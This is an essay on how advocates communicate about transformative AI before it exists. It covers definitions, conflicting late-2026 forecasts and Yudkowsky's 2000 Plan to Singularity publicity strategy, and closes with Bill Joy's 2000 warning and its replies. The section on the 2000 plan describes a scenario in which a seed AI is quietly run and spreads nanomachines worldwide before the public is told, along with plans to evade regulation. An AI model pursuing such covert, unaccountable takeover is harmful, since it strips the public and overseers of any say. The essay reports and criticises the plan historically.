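# Public communication about transformative AI before it arrives

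## What advocates must decide before transformative AI exists

Since the 1990s a small but growing number of people have expected artificial intelligence (AI) to change human life about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Whether they looked forward to the change or dreaded it, they wanted other people to fund, regulate, stop or at least think about a technology that did not exist yet. So they argued over when to go public, whom to tell first, what to say and how bluntly. Those involved have ranged from the futurists who wrote a publicity plan in 2000 to the company leaders who called for a slowdown in 2026.

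### Terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority that year. The statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this scale in its surveys, as described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Transformative AI belongs somewhere near agriculture on the scale.

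Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any accountant but cannot advise a client. A superintelligence would be that far ahead of people at advising clients too, as well as at physics and persuasion. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a glossary entry on a web forum, defines superintelligence by its level of ability and transformative AI by its effect on the world, so AI might transform society without being superintelligent. Most forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable person, though each forecaster defines it differently.

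An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second kind includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose any say over where and how they live. A disaster can kill a large share of humanity without being existential. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concerns catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, which would mean some 800 million deaths but still leave survivors who might recover. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in December 2024 about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer of 10% covers both outcomes, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone.

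Framing is the choice of which aspect of the same facts to emphasize. A town council that wants to close a street to cars can talk about children's safety or about trade for the cafés, and will win different allies with each. Advocates can likewise present AI as a matter of extinction, jobs or national rivalry. Wording seems to influence even specialists. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, although the two milestones sound much the same. The surveyors do not know why the answers are 56 years apart, but they think definitions and wording may account for part of the gap.

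The Overton window is the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming absurd. A politician who proposed banning smoking in restaurants in 1960 would have seemed absurd, but by 2010 many countries had such a ban. For AI, the window matters most when advocates discuss remedies. An advocate may privately favour an international halt to development but hesitate to say so.

### The four decisions

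Anyone who wants to discuss transformative AI before it exists must decide when to speak, to whom, what to say and in what tone. The reaction to one news story shows all four decisions. On 5 November 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR's researchers concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the models now help with the research.

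Advocates can speak decades ahead, wait for a demonstration that anybody can understand, or hold back until the danger is close. Speaking early gives people more time to prepare, but advocates may lose trust if a warning sounds strange or does not come true on time. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published new forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that the modelling might contain errors and that they had wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent.

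Advocates can address insiders who already work on the subject, experts in neighbouring fields, officials, or the general public. Experts can check an argument, but they can also build the technology, and officials can make rules. The public can put pressure on officials but can check very little. Different audiences can get different material. For example, METR's researchers saw internal data at Anthropic, while the public got METR's conclusions without most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

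A message about transformative AI can stress its promise, its danger, how soon it will arrive, a remedy, or any combination of these. Lifland and colleagues gave a date of 2027, warned that companies are not on track to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and proposed an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A speaker who stresses promise instead will find the public harder to persuade than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

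Tone varies independently of content. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responding to METR's finding by saying, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, describing himself as "scared, sad, and angry". Some speakers admit that they choose their tone for its effect. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That is candid, but it leaves listeners unsure how much of the urgency reflects his forecast and how much is meant to spur them on.

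### Why speaking in advance is hard

Advocates have no existing example of transformative AI to show an audience, and even a plain definition may not get the idea across. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered his organisation's definition misunderstood it, which he thought understandable. Part of the problem is the comparison with past revolutions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to, even with examples such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs.

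The speakers also disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and they keep revising their estimates. Listeners who hear a new date every few months have some reason to stop paying attention. In December 2025 Hassabis thought that AGI could be five to ten years away; in October 2026 he put it at two to three. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he and his colleagues expected that AI would be able to replace the company's researchers too during 2027.

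However, revisions in one direction can mean that the earlier forecasts were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events), AI experts and the general public had all underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result supports his view, though he also judged his own forecasts too slow. Eighteen months is too short a test to show who is right about AGI.

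Finally, talking about a technology can change how it develops. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly on this ground. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement that an exact account of what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the material commercially sensitive, and outsiders cannot tell which motive weighed more. Even without technical detail, a message can have this effect if it persuades a capable reader that the technology is possible and worth building.

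A successful warning may keep its own forecast from coming true. Lifland and colleagues expect their milestone in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development. If governments listened and imposed a pause, 2027 would pass without the milestone, and the forecast would look wrong to everyone who had forgotten the condition.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

According to Mother Jones, by November 2026 the leading AI systems had become superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and very good at breaking into computers. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Inc. Russia reports that a series of independent technical checks had succeeded by 27 November, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised one.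 These systems still do not update their knowledge from experience as people do, and they can lose track of information over a long conversation. It is uncertain how much they speed up the development of their successors. METR estimates that Anthropic is working at somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), while OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace on a similar measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in a METR study of publicly available models called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

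Forecasts of general AI differ by about a generation. The table below compares the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel with three others from the autumn. One of these is from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that Benaich predicted AGI without defining it.

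| Forecaster | What is to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, November 2026 | AGI | 65% before 2028, up from 50% |
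| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it | Median 2050 |

The groups at the two ends of the table mean nearly the same thing by general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Apart from the limit on cost, the AI Futures Project's test, "better than top human experts", is stricter, yet its forecasters expect a system to pass it two decades sooner.

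Some of the gap comes from the survey's timing and wording. The institute ran it in April and May, months before METR's report, and asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it arrives. But the median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The experts' 25% chance of arrival by 2039 rests on the same assumption, so without it the chance is roughly one in five.

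Neither group has a perfect record. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A Claude model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. The AI Futures Project relies most on METR's report for its newest dates, and outsiders cannot see the report's best evidence. The group now infers a speed-up whose probability, less than three months earlier, was under 4% in even its most aggressive model. Zvi Mowshowitz also expects fast progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

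The institute's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have had an effect on the scale of agriculture or larger. This forecast is bolder than you would expect from the panel's AGI date. An advocate in late 2026 can therefore cite serious forecasters for a date next year or for one in mid-century, and has to decide which to present to an audience.

### Who speaks, and to what end

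Futurists were the first to speak publicly about transformative AI. Around 2000, some called themselves Singularitarians because they worked to bring about the Singularity, meaning the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the change that follows. Research institutes followed, most of them small non-profits with a few staff and their own positions to defend. Academics spoke from university posts and had reputations to protect. Campaign groups collected signatures and lobbied governments. Much of the warning now comes from the companies that build AI, which have the best access to the evidence but also sell the product, and from employees who sometimes contradict them.

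People who warn publicly about AI are less independent of one another than readers might assume from a long list of names. Mother Jones describes those who warn of existential risk from AI as a small world, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Warnings from people who know each other well are weaker evidence than the same number of warnings from strangers.

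Advocates have also had different goals. Some early advocates hoped to hasten the technology, which was the aim of the Plan to Singularity (2000), while most later ones want to slow it down or steer it. These goals affect whom they try to reach first. An early futurist was looking for people who would help build a superintelligence, whereas a campaigner in 2026 is more likely to be looking for votes to restrain the builders.

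## The Plan to Singularity of 2000 and its timetable for telling the public

On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who was then 20, announced a plan to bring about the Singularity by 2010. He posted the announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), to the Extropian mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The book-length plan covered programming languages, patents, fundraising and survival stations in space. About a tenth of it was about what to tell other people about the Singularity, and when.

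The Extropians mostly talked among themselves. Harvey Newstrom, a veteran of their list, recalled in an exchange with Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: Nextropians*, that it had once admitted only paying members and forbidden them to pass messages on. The Extropians' idea of the Singularity owed much to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He debated the idea on the list in September 1998 with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserves a selection of their posts.

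Yudkowsky wanted less debate and more action, so in April 1999 he started a smaller list for Singularitarians, with the stated goal of reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible". In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported a common complaint that nobody talking on the Extropian list had the resources to do anything. He vetted each applicant to the new list and asked members to treat posts as semi-confidential. Because the movement had more talent than money, he also expected to require less dedication from "any random millionaire" who showed an interest.

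### A race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it surpasses people. He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, by which he meant building machines molecule by molecule. He expected powerful organisations to turn it into weapons, and thought the resulting war might kill everyone on Earth. He believed a superintelligence could prevent this if it came first. He guessed that, at the pace of research in 2000, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, so the AI project had ten years to make up. His rule for choosing among kinds of Singularity was, in effect, "we can't afford to be picky".

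The publicity strategy follows from this race. Yudkowsky did not think he needed the public's permission, and he did not count on its money. He noted that even charities that ask for small donations typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors. He estimated that he needed around $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to keep going for three years, which one or two rich supporters could cover. He lacked talented programmers and backers and feared that opponents might slow the work, so he wanted publicity to gain supporters without creating opposition.

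These goals conflict, because an article exciting enough to recruit a programmer may also alarm a politician. In section 1.3 Yudkowsky described the circumstances that would make the plan easiest to carry out. Silicon Valley would have rich Singularitarians, and open-source programmers, who share their code freely, would believe in seed AI. Firms that rent out supercomputers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. Politicians would not interfere, television would not cover the subject, and people hostile to technology would be worrying about something else. He admitted this was probably too much to hope for.

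### Whom to tell, and when

Yudkowsky called his publicity strategy "memetics", after "meme", an idea that passes from person to person. He divided it into three stages.

| Stage | Audience | Means | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | Founders, funders, writers and exceptional programmers | Websites, and articles in technology and science-fiction publications | None |
| Middle term | Silicon Valley as a whole | *Wired* magazine, sympathetic editors, and respected figures such as the programmer Eric S. Raymond | A Singularity Institute exists to serve as a reputable "front" organisation |
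| Long term | The general public | Material that makes a good first impression, with the strangest ideas toned down | Only when necessary, or when supporters have the resources for a public controversy |

For the first stage, Yudkowsky offered a rule of thumb that it takes at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian. He counted only people who actually read the article, and by "helpful" he meant likely to do some work. An audience already comfortable with radical technology should produce about ten times as many recruits per reader. On these figures, ten recruits would take 10,000 ordinary readers or 1,000 well-chosen ones, so a science-fiction magazine was a better place to start than a national newspaper. He based the rule on slight evidence, his experience with one of his own websites, and claimed only that it was right to within a factor of about ten.

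In earlier drafts of the second stage, Singularitarians approached prominent people directly. Yudkowsky dropped this idea because he concluded that most of the people he wanted had stopped taking unsolicited approaches in order to protect their sanity. They would have to read an article, become interested and make contact themselves.

The timing of the third stage was a compromise between two concerns. If Singularitarians waited until a public controversy had begun, their opponents would speak first. But Yudkowsky also wrote that if they could get all the way to the Singularity without it becoming a matter of public policy, "I think maybe we should." He expected the mainstream media to notice the subject once it became popular among technology enthusiasts. At that point, he thought, supporters should address the public first if they had the resources, using mild terms and raising the more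 disturbing ideas only when those were about to come out anyway.

This timetable is looser than it looks. Yudkowsky introduced it by saying that, with so many conflicting audiences and deadlines, "I say we wing it." He also did not treat every mention in the general press as premature. In *Re: Singularity in the newspapers*, from February 2000, he welcomed a newspaper article about the Singularity and said "we need more of them".

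Yudkowsky also argued against relying on silence. He thought the Singularity was such a powerful idea that if his group did not spread it, someone else would. Everyone would find out eventually, and hostile versions would circulate whatever Singularitarians did. They could get in first with favourable ideas, spread better ones, prepare replies, or "corrupt the negative memes" so that these did not lead to active opposition. He had reasoned similarly for some years. In a December 1996 message, *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he said he did not want to make the Singularity a self-righteous cause, but if it was bound to become one, he might add a little self-righteousness himself to keep out worse kinds.

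Yudkowsky also argued that since ordinary people would hear of the Singularity anyway, the ethical question of leaving them out of it was "somewhat moot". That does not follow, because the argument shows only that secrecy would probably fail. This is a practical reason not to depend on secrecy, but it leaves open whether secrecy would be right if it worked. This matters because he still hoped that it might work. In the last step of the plan, the project would quietly rent the best available computer, the new mind would develop nanotechnology within days, and tiny machines would multiply around the world. The Singularity would be made public only when there were enough of these machines to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

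Yudkowsky had practical reasons for wanting the plan to end quietly. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) predicted that a Singularity that happened in public, and took longer than milliseconds, would be "a madhouse". The previous August, in *Re: Singularity?*, he had told the Extropians that it would all be over before anyone had time to panic, "Or at least that's the idea." After reading the passage about the tiny machines, the subscriber John Grigg remarked cheerfully that taking control might upset the powers that be. In *Re: Congratulations Eliezer!*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that he knew, corrected a grammatical error in the passage, and said he was working on a fuller treatment.

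### The future shock scale

Yudkowsky decided how much to tell each audience by using a scale he had published on a web page in 1999 and named after Alvin Toffler's book *Future Shock*. Toffler argued that accelerating change would overwhelm people. Wilson (2019) describes the symptoms in *Back to the 'Future Shock'* as including confusion, anxiety and withdrawal into apathy. Yudkowsky's scale ranks people by the technologies that no longer overwhelm them.

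| Level | What a person at this level can consider calmly | Typical members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person, including most journalists and politicians |
| 1 | The frontiers of current technology, such as virtual reality, and living to be a hundred | Early adopters, programmers, readers of *Wired* |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
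| 3 | Nanotechnology, AI as intelligent as a person, copying a human mind into a computer | Transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond human intelligence, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

A person can know a great deal about a technology and still find it shocking. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) complained that people were using the scale to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant it to describe what they could accept without shock. He joked that New Agers were at about level minus 3 by the original test, since pyramids could still impress them. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted nanotechnology, told readers they could find their own level by noticing that the levels below it seem boring and the levels above it seem flaky. It called such a scale a key tool of "memetic engineering" and suggested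 rewording the ideas at level 4 to make them friendlier to newcomers.

Yudkowsky advised avoiding jumps of more than two levels where possible, because shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. A writer addressing people at level 1 can therefore go up to level 3. The writer can discuss nanotechnology and AI, and mention that nobody can foresee what a more intelligent mind would do. The writer should not describe "Powers", his word for superintelligences with almost godlike abilities, and should leave out the feedback by which an AI that improves itself becomes better at improving itself.

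The advice does not work for the largest audience, the general public, who are at level 0. Yudkowsky conceded that a writer can say little about the Singularity below level 3, so he accepted that ordinary readers might have to face a jump of three levels. He also made an exception to his advice to leave out feedback. For writers who needed "a fast dose of future shock", he recommended asking what happens when computers that double in speed every two years are doing the research themselves. Yudkowsky (1999) had already boasted in *Re: Singularitarians* that a version of this question could still reduce people to "a state of catatonic shock".

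In the same message, Yudkowsky described how expert disagreements look to people lower on the scale. He and Hanson were at opposite ends of the Extropian list's spectrum, since Hanson doubted that a single mind could improve itself in isolation from the wider economy. Yudkowsky thought a science-fiction fan would notice the difference, but an average person would just see two people predicting gigantic upheavals. The public can therefore miss the dispute that matters most to the people discussing transformative AI.

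The scale also encourages its users to think that people at higher levels are right. A later essay, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, criticises this assumption. If you form your estimates rationally, you cannot expect in advance that your next estimate will be more radical, yet people mostly move up the scale. The essay attributes this to people picturing only the most likely future. A novice might give four technologies, among them nanotechnology and faster-than-light travel, a 20% chance each. An expert might give nanotechnology 70%, faster-than-light travel 8% and the other two 1% each. Both expect the same number of technologies on average, 0.8. But if they round each chance to yes or no, the novice pictures a future with none of them, while the expert pictures one with nanotechnology and so looks more radical.

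Readers of the essay objected that the scale had never measured belief. One compared moving up it to standing beside a cliff every day until the height stops being frightening. Another, a former Singularitarian, said he could discuss any scenario calmly without believing it would happen. On that reading, the scale is a reasonable guide to how a reader will feel, but not to whether the reader ought to agree. Yudkowsky's strategy does not obviously account for someone like Hanson, who could consider the Singularity calmly and still rejected the argument for it.

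### First-, second- and third-step documents

Yudkowsky thought in 2000 that the web had changed the ethics of popular writing. He believed traditional journalists considered it a form of lying to present only part of an idea to make a better impression, and he said he would have found this hard to dispute in 1990. But a magazine article could now include a web address where interested readers could find the complete argument. He therefore proposed judging the article together with everything it directed readers to.

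He sorted documents by when a newcomer would meet them:

- First-step documents are articles, television interviews and any web pages to which outsiders link. Most readers will never have heard of the Singularity.
- Second-step documents are the sites to which the articles refer. They reach people whom the article has interested, amused or horrified enough to look further.
- Third-step documents are everything else on the subject, for committed readers and long-time Singularitarians.

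Yudkowsky placed the plan in the third group, along with some of his technical writing. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he had warned that he was writing for people who knew the issues well enough to have taken a position on them. His letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, printed in March 2000, was closer to a first step. The letter, as reproduced in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), corrected a columnist who had defined the Singularity as the rushing pace of technological change.

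Yudkowsky had been quoted out of context and had learned that journalists pick the most exciting sentence. In *Re: Present dangers to transhumanism*, Yudkowsky (1999) concluded that this is why popular authors repeat all their premises just when the argument reaches its climax. *The Plan to Singularity* went further, recommending that a first-step article be simple and innocuous enough for a reader to repeat its highlights to friends, in any order, without causing panic.

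This scheme is weak because most readers stop at the first step. Yudkowsky's own figure was one useful recruit per 1,000 readers. More than that would presumably follow a link, but he expected many to lose interest sooner. The links let readers check what he had left out, but they could not make up for omitting something that would have changed the minds of those who read only the article.

### Invariance under the whole story

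Yudkowsky knew that writers who were allowed to leave things out might mislead people, so he gave them a rule, "invariance under the whole story". A partial account may differ from the full one in scale and detail, but its logic and emotional content must stay the same. He derived two tests from this rule. Someone who later reads the full account should not feel that the first document was a lie, and writers must not make statements they do not believe or appeal to emotions they would not judge fit for their own use.

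Suppose that in 2000 a writer who shares Yudkowsky's beliefs has 2,500 words in a computer magazine for readers at level 1. The writer expects a seed AI to become a Power and rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. The article says that computers may one day do research better than people, and that this could help cure diseases and end poverty but attempting it carries serious risks. It doesn't mention rebuilding the solar system, an omission the rule permits. A reader may picture a clever machine in a laboratory, but if they later read the full account, they will find the same benefits and dangers on a larger scale. Yudkowsky thought such a reader would blame their own lack of imagination, not the writer.

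The writer still has to include the risks, however. An article that described only the cures would make a different argument from the full account, in which readers have to weigh the benefits against the danger. Yudkowsky described a similar tactic as unethical, in which someone lets people become attached to a wonderful prospect and then uses that attachment to persuade them that there is no risk.

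The writer also may not fill the gap with a tamer prediction. If the article promised a machine that would stay in its laboratory and advise human scientists, readers who went on to the plan would see that the writer had never believed it. Yudkowsky gave a similar example, in which a writer describes a few people with enhanced intelligence making scientific advances. He said he could not write this himself because it was not the Singularity he believed in, and he recommended vagueness instead.

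The rule is more demanding than most advice on publicity, and a critic can check whether a writer has followed it. It is less clear about facts that concern the writer rather than the technology. Yudkowsky wanted first-step documents to omit the address of the Singularitarian mailing list, and even the fact that a Singularitarian group existed. Under this policy, every sentence in the magazine article could be true. But a reader who later found the plan would learn that the article came from a movement that hoped to finish its work before the public took an interest, and could reasonably feel deceived. The rule leaves the writer, who has an interest in the answer, to decide which facts belong to the logic of the story and which are detail.

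### The Ten Suggestions

The day after announcing the plan, Yudkowsky posted *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a summary of its advice in mock-biblical English. He told fellow transhumanists to ask audiences to take the subject seriously and to keep a sense of humour. They should give enough future shock to be felt, but not so much that the audience "runs screaming into the night". The last suggestion restated the rule of invariance.

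Emotion takes up more of the list than any other subject. Writers who feel strongly should "unashamedly" make the audience feel the same. They should begin by offering knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor, rather than immortality or wealth, because audiences have learned to find those desires unacceptable in themselves. Yudkowsky explained in the plan that many people believe the unnatural is immoral and see eternal life as unnatural, so promising more of it makes things worse. He suggested appealing instead to motives that feel higher than the objection, such as courage in the face of the unknown or the wish to heal the world.

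He also advised presenting these attractions before the risks, because he thought someone who already cared about the goal would be better able to accept the dangers of reaching it. He acknowledged that a critic could call this leading the reader "down the garden path", and wrote that whether it was that or sound judgement depended on what the correct answer was. This describes the technique honestly but is a poor defence of it, since a writer who is wrong about the answer will use it just as confidently.

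Yudkowsky's advice on caveats was more practical. He told writers to leave the "endless caveats" out of a magazine article and put them on the web pages it referred to. Scientists learn to mention every objection, but a magazine article has only about 2,500 words, and its readers know it can't cover everything. Here too, people who read only the article get the more confident version.

Subscribers replied under the heading *Re: Memetics: The 10 Suggestions*. Anders Sandberg (2000), a fellow transhumanist, proposed carving the list on stone tablets and agreed that far too many transhumanists ignored the advice about limiting future shock. Robert Bradbury (2000) joked that softening the shock "takes half the fun out of it". Yudkowsky (2000) answered that his first commandment would be to enjoy the work but never to indulge yourself at the expense of your goals. Any movement whose members like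 being more radical than their neighbours faces this conflict between enjoyment and goals.

The novelist Damien Broderick disputed Yudkowsky's first suggestion, that writers should not feign disbelief in their own subject. In remarks that Yudkowsky (2000) quoted in his reply, Broderick defended the practice as a way to "cosy up to the conventional reader" before showing that the idea might not be so crazy. Yudkowsky had argued in the plan that the audience you want will take you at your word and not bother with the subject, while hostile readers will see through the pretence. Broderick was drawing on his experience writing for the general public and admitted that the approach might or might not work, and neither man had tested his view on readers.

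### Openness, secrecy and the law

Yudkowsky was unusually open for someone who hoped to avoid attention. He put the whole strategy on the web, where any journalist or legislator could read it. He saw no point in toning down the advanced pages, because opponents would accuse Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity "regardless of whether or not we admit to it". He wanted the future Singularity Institute to publish its accounts and salaries, and to let staff leave with the code and start a rival institute if the board misused its power.

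Yudkowsky was equally open about evading the law, writing in section 1.5 that supporters should be prepared to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He thought a complete ban in the United States was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, but he wanted to prepare for one. The project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, and should keep copies of its materials in several countries. If it had to go underground, programmers could hide their identities and submit encrypted code. He had already dropped a plan to run the final program on computers across the internet, largely because such a public target might attract protest or legislation.

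He also had a political reason to announce the preparations. If legislators could see that a ban would merely drive the project abroad, he thought there was "some slight chance" that they would not pass one. He still kept some things back. He said that a few laws could force the project to move, but saw no need to specify them.

Yudkowsky did not think the public had a right to decide about the Singularity. He said its deepest questions were engineering questions and wanted to leave them to the engineers. He doubted that a vote of Singularitarians, or even of the whole planet, would help, because treating the matter as political would invite governments and television commentators to interfere. He distrusted power, including that of the board on which he expected to sit, but the safeguards he proposed protected the engineers from the board and gave people outside the project no say.

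The blog post *democracy at thetranshumapalooza* (2007) argued that futurists who hope for technologies powerful enough to get around political conflict encourage contempt for politics and for ordinary people, even when they hold progressive ideals themselves. The post was about transhumanists and Singularitarians in general, not Yudkowsky's plan specifically, but the plan fits the description closely. In Yudkowsky's defence, he believed that the alternative was a war that could kill everyone, and someone who accepted that forecast might excuse a good deal of secrecy. But the public had no chance to examine the forecast before others acted on it.

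### What became of the plan

The plan was a working strategy for only about half a year. In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later did its own public outreach. He then added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. His reasons were technical. In May he had released a new version of his seed AI design, announcing in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived." He now thought a private research team might build a seed AI with fewer resources, so he no longer saw a need for open-source volunteers or a whole new industry, but he kept the old strategy as a fallback. He did not list the advice on publicity among the obsolete parts, and a small private team would have needed the public even less.

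Neither a seed AI nor nanotechnological war had arrived by 2010. By then Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about the value of speed. In the plan he had worried that a nervous board might meddle with the AI's design at the last moment, for example by demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. A year after the plan, the design of an AI's goals had become his main subject. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) distinguished creating a mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world, and set out how to build a benevolent one.

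He explained his earlier mistake in the autobiographical essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). He recalled believing in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could. Someone who believes this and fears a nanotechnological war has good reason to hurry. Once he gave up the belief, hurrying meant building a superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it benevolent. The institute he co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns to stop the kind of project he planned in 2000.

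This reversal also affects how to judge his advice to present the attractions first. By his own standard, that advice was either good judgement or misleading, depending on who was right about the risks, and he later concluded that he had been wrong. A programmer who joined in 2000 because of an article that followed the advice would have accepted a danger that its writer did not yet understand. The rule of invariance did not prevent this, because it requires writers to be faithful to what they believe, and Yudkowsky believed in the plan.

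## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the nanotechnology precedent

Yudkowsky had hoped that sympathetic editors at *Wired*, a magazine that celebrated digital technology, would introduce its readers to the Singularity once an institute existed to vouch for the idea. In April 2000, three months before he co-founded that institute, *Wired* ran a long article about intelligent machines that argued for stopping their development. Its author, Bill Joy, was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had co-chaired a committee that advised the American president on information technology. He did not belong to any futurist group.

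In the article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which explodes once and which only a state can afford to build, a self-copying germ or machine could keep spreading after a single escape, and a few people with cheap equipment might be able to make one. If a microscopic machine and all its copies each made one copy every hour, there would be about a trillion of them after 40 hours. Joy feared both accidents and the "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

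Joy expected the dangers to arrive one after another. In the inventor Ray Kurzweil's summary of the argument, *Promise + Peril* (2000), college laboratories would soon be able to make designer germs, and self-copying machines the size of molecules would come later. If people survived both, they would then face robots more intelligent than themselves. Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed, a robot species was "only a small step" away.

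Joy proposed relinquishment, or giving up whole lines of research because the knowledge was too dangerous. He committed to this himself and hoped that other scientists would also refuse such work. But he had written that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and it was hard to see how scattered refusals could stop the research under those conditions.

### The replies

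Kurzweil, who later helped to start the Singularity Summits, agreed with Joy about the danger and had helped to bring it to his attention. In public debates he often defended Joy against people who thought such machines were impossible. But he objected to abandoning entire fields. He argued that nanotechnology came from a general trend towards smaller components and that many groups were pursuing it for different reasons, so nobody could simply cancel it. Giving it up, he said, would sacrifice medical treatments and drive the work underground, leaving the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. Yudkowsky had similarly predicted that a ban on AI would drive the work underground, and he planned to go underground himself.

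Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, which would rule out particular designs. The Foresight Institute had proposed a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had suggested a design in which machines have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a central server, so that whoever controls the server can stop the copying.

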